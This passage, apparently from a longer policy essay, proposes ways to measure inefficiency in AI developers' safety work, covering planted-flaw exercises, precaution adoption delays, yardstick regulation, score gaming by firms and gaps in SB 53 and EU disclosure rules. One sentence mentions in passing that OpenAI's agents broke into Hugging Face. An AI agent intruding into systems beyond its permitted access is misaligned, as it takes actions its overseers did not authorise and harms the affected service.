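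Fixing the resources for the task separates how efficiently a developer works from how much it invests. Birch, the invented developer with 30 excellent engineers, would do well even though it employs too few of them. An independent team using the best published methods should also do the task. Comparing its result with the developers' results would reveal bad habits that all the developers share, which DEA cannot detect.

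The study could also compare the engineers' results in the exercise with their own routine work. If Alder's five engineers find 40 flaws in the exercise but 28 of 50 in their routine work, with the same time and compute, their routine efficiency is 0.70 (28 ÷ 40).

However, a developer may send its best people to an exercise, and they may work at a pace they could not keep up for a year. Choosing participants at random would solve the first problem. A longer exercise would reduce the second but not eliminate it, so some of the gap between 28 and 40 may reflect rest that people need.

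### Timing the adoption of cheap precautions

Some precautions cost so little that a tight budget cannot explain a long delay in adopting them. Checking that test computers can't reach the internet is one example. For each precaution like this, a researcher would record when someone published it, roughly what it costs and when each developer began to use it. Thirty precautions at six developers would give 180 delays.

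This design stays close to the definition of X-inefficiency because it concerns methods that are already known. It compares how quickly developers adopt precautions that help sell the product with how quickly they adopt equally inexpensive ones that don't. If developers take two months to adopt the precautions that help sales and ten months to adopt the others, weak pressure is a plausible reason.

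The calculation must include developers that have not adopted a precaution by the end of the study. Suppose four developers take two, three, five and eight months to adopt one, and two still haven't after a year. The four adopters average 4.5 months, but the average for all six is at least 7 months (42 ÷ 6).

Hindsight is the biggest danger, because researchers who choose precautions after an accident will favour the one that would have prevented it. A panel should therefore choose precautions when they are published, before anyone knows which will matter. Developers should explain at the time why they reject one, since a check that suits one company's systems may be useless at another. Researchers would need to confirm that staff run the check and keep running it, because some managers in Leibenstein's evidence adopted better methods and later dropped them.

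### Watching what follows an outside shock

A rival's release or a new legal duty changes the pressure on a developer on a known date. A researcher with records from before and after that date could compare developers that the change affects strongly with those it affects less. For example, a rival's new model should put more pressure on a company that depends on revenue from AI subscriptions than on one whose parent has other large businesses.

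A researcher could also compare companies just above a legal threshold with companies just below it. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. There may be only one or two companies close to that threshold on each side.

Other events can easily spoil this design. The European Commission gained the power to demand information from AI developers on 2 August 2026, a date that ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave a year in advance. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face weeks before the power took effect. If safety work improved that autumn, either event could have been the cause, and some developers may have made their changes during the year's notice.

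A rival's release may also raise safety teams' output for reasons unrelated to competitive pressure. If the rival sells the new model to the public, safety teams elsewhere can use it to find flaws faster. The study should also run for several years, because early gains may not last. The iron ore mines that Schmitz studied at first raised their productivity partly by postponing maintenance.

### Seventy-two observations from six firms

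Six developers tracked over twelve quarters give 72 observations, which sounds like a reasonable sample. But a well-run developer in March is usually still well run in June, so each new quarter adds little information about how developers differ. A standard formula shows how little:

effective observations = developers × quarters ÷ (1 + (quarters − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between one developer's results in different quarters. If r is 0.8, the 72 observations give as much information as about seven independent ones (72 ÷ 9.8). If r is 1, they give as much as six.

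Suppose three of the six developers come under stronger pressure, and all three improve more than any of the others. There are 20 ways to choose three developers from six, so chance would put the three biggest improvements in that group one time in 20. If the researcher would have been equally interested in seeing those three improve least, the chance of getting one result or the other is one in ten. So even the clearest possible pattern would be weak evidence.

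Team-level data help when pressure differs between teams within a company. For example, six developers with four safety teams each could pick two teams by lot and report those teams' results to the board every quarter. Each developer has six possible pairs, so there are 46,656 possible combinations across all six (6⁶). If the reported teams improved more than the others at every company, luck would be a very unlikely explanation. However, this experiment would test pressure from the board, which may work differently from pressure from rivals. When a rival's release affects all four teams at each company, the researcher again has only six cases, one per developer.

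Data on individual tasks make each team's score more precise. If luck moves the result of a single task by about 20 percent, it moves the average of 25 tasks by about 4 percent (20 ÷ √25). That makes it easier to see whether a particular team improved, but it doesn't increase the number of developers in the study.

### Tools that move the frontier

AI tools can change safety work during a three-year study. Suppose a team finds 16 planted flaws per 1,000 hours and an independent reference team finds 20, so the first team's efficiency is 0.80. A year later, with new tools, the first team finds 24 and the reference team finds 40. The first team's output per hour has risen by half, but its efficiency has fallen to 0.60. A researcher without a reference team would see only the rise in output and might attribute it to competition.

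The Malmquist index can separate the two changes only if someone measures best practice each time, so the reference team should repeat the exercise every quarter with the latest publicly available tools. New tools take time to learn, so a gap that closes within three months is weak evidence of bad management, while one that lasts a year is stronger evidence.

The tasks will become too easy. Once every team finds all 50 flaws, researchers can't use the scores to tell good teams from average ones. They would have to add harder flaws and keep some old ones in each round so that they can compare results over time.

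### What happens once someone keeps score

A team that knows its score depends on planted flaws will look for those flaws. Regulators of water and electricity companies have dealt with similar behaviour for decades. A local monopoly has little reason to cut its costs if it can pass them on to customers. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) proposed that each firm's price should depend on the costs of identical firms elsewhere.

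Three water companies might spend $80, $90 and $100 per household. If each may charge the average cost of the other two, their prices are $95, $90 and $85. The first company earns $15 per household, the second breaks even and the third loses $15. If the third cuts its cost by $10, its loss shrinks by the full $10, because its own cost has no effect on its price. In Shleifer's model, every firm ends up choosing the amount of cost-cutting that is best for society.

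Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000), in *Yardstick competition*, list conditions for this to work, including comparable firms and output that outsiders can verify. Safety work at AI developers meets neither condition well. They also warn that firms may neglect unmeasured quality, that staff may lose some of their own motivation and that firms may invest less in things that help the whole industry. All three could do harm at an AI developer, where many people chose safety work out of conviction and published research also helps rivals.

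Such schemes have a fairly good record on costs. American hospitals became more efficient after Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, introduced a similar one, although it needed extra rules to protect quality. British universities competed harder for research money once it depended on results, but this threatened their teaching. Oxera's *Yardstick competition* (2018) notes that costs still differed widely among electricity distributors after two decades. Those gaps could reflect noisy data or different operating conditions, which would also complicate a comparison of AI developers.

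Reliability has caused more trouble. *Acting on Performance-Based Regulation* (2000) describes American regulators who were surprised by power failures that may have resulted from cost-cutting, which no performance standard had restrained. Safety poses a closely similar problem, since outages are rare and a company can save money on reliability for years before one occurs.

Firms also learn to improve their scores without improving their work. *Strategic Behaviour under Regulation Benchmarking* (Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt, 2003) reports a survey of eight electricity regulators, several of whom had seen companies shift costs between regulated and competitive businesses. Companies also argued over definitions, and one regulator was asked to count network length as an input instead of an output.

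They then used DEA on data from 28 American utilities to calculate what such tactics could earn. If one utility inflated its costs by 5 percent just before a review, its efficiency score would fall from 0.68 to 0.64. Its allowed revenue would still rise by 3.6 percent, because the regulator's formula started from the utility's reported costs and limited the savings the utility had to make each year. Merging this utility with one on the frontier would raise their allowed revenue by about 10 percent without making either more efficient.

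A safety team could use similar tactics, such as leaving easy flaws unfixed in December if scoring starts in January. A developer could move its least productive safety staff to a product budget during the quarter being scored. Jamasb and colleagues recommend auditing firms and comparing their costs in review years with those in other years. Scoring safety teams at unannounced times would make both tactics harder.

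The Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Benchmarking or Yardstick Regulation* advises regulators to prefer general measures, such as cost per kilowatt-hour, to detailed ones, such as maintenance cost per kilowatt-hour, because general measures leave firms free to find the best method. The share of serious planted flaws that reach customers is a better measure in this respect than the number of tests per engineer.

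With so few developers, collusion is another risk, because all of them would look efficient if they agreed to work slowly. In *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*, Chong and Huet (2006) modelled two identical firms under this kind of regulation and found that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth. A study could apply this by giving public credit to a developer that reports its own unused capacity. Mergers would also make developers harder to compare. According to Jamasb and colleagues, the British energy regulator estimated that it loses information worth £32 million when electricity distributors merge, and there are more distributors than frontier AI developers.

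The study would also need to supplement scores with visits from people who understand the work. A 2025 review of the English and Welsh water industry concluded that the regulator had relied too heavily on a desk-based statistical approach and paid too little attention to each company's circumstances, according to Frontier Economics' *Insights from the Cunliffe Review*.

For these reasons, a first study should probably carry no rewards or penalties. But developers would then have little reason to collect the data. Oxera's *Information disclosure regulation* (2018) observes that firms without competitive pressure may not produce the relevant information at all.

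### What the law already makes developers disclose

Under SB 53, whose text appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. About every three months, it sends the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The law doesn't require it to report how many people, how much compute or how much money it devotes to safety.

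Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but these reports are exempt from public records requests. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the state will publish only an annual summary without names. A researcher could not use that summary to compare developers.

Checking the disclosures is also difficult. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required annual independent audits from 2030. Those audits would have checked only whether a developer followed its own safety protocol, so a developer could have passed even if it used a third of its staff unproductively.

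The European Union's code comes closer to what a study needs. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless an exception applies. Each report must describe the resources that evaluation teams received. Under the code, these should include adequate staff, compute and engineering support, but no units are specified, so a developer might report only that resources were "adequate", without the figures a researcher needs.

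| What a study needs | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours and compute for each safety team | Nothing | A description for evaluation teams only |
| Work done by AI agents | Nothing | A description of how the model helps to develop, oversee or evaluate models, without hours |
| Results on comparable tasks | Summaries of each developer's own assessments | Full evaluation results and at least five random samples from each, but no common tasks |
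| Staff kept free for emergencies | Nothing | Nothing |
| Dates when precautions began | Major changes to the framework, published within 30 days | A dated log of changes to the framework |
| Speed of response to incidents | Confidential incident reports | Start and end dates, causes and the developer's response |

The study of cheap precautions could begin with these documents, since both sets of rules leave a dated record of major changes. Signatories must also be able to justify their choice of safety methods to the AI Office on request, which could help researchers tell whether a developer decided against a precaution or neglected it. But many cheap checks are too small to appear in a framework, so researchers would still have to ask developers about them.

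The code's list of facts to report about an incident leaves out when the developer learned that its model was involved, even though the reporting deadlines, which range from two to 15 days, run from that moment. Without that date, a researcher can't separate slow detection from a slow response. A developer with spare staff like Elm's should respond faster once it knows of a problem, but it may not notice problems any sooner.

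Auditors under the White House accord could ask for the missing figures if developers first agreed on common units. The most useful additions would be hours and compute for each team, hours worked by agents, the number of people free for emergencies and the time of the first alarm. Confidentiality would remain a problem, because readers could easily guess which of six unnamed developers had the largest safety team. Researchers could avoid this by publishing only the average change within developers, but then the public would not learn which companies waste the most.
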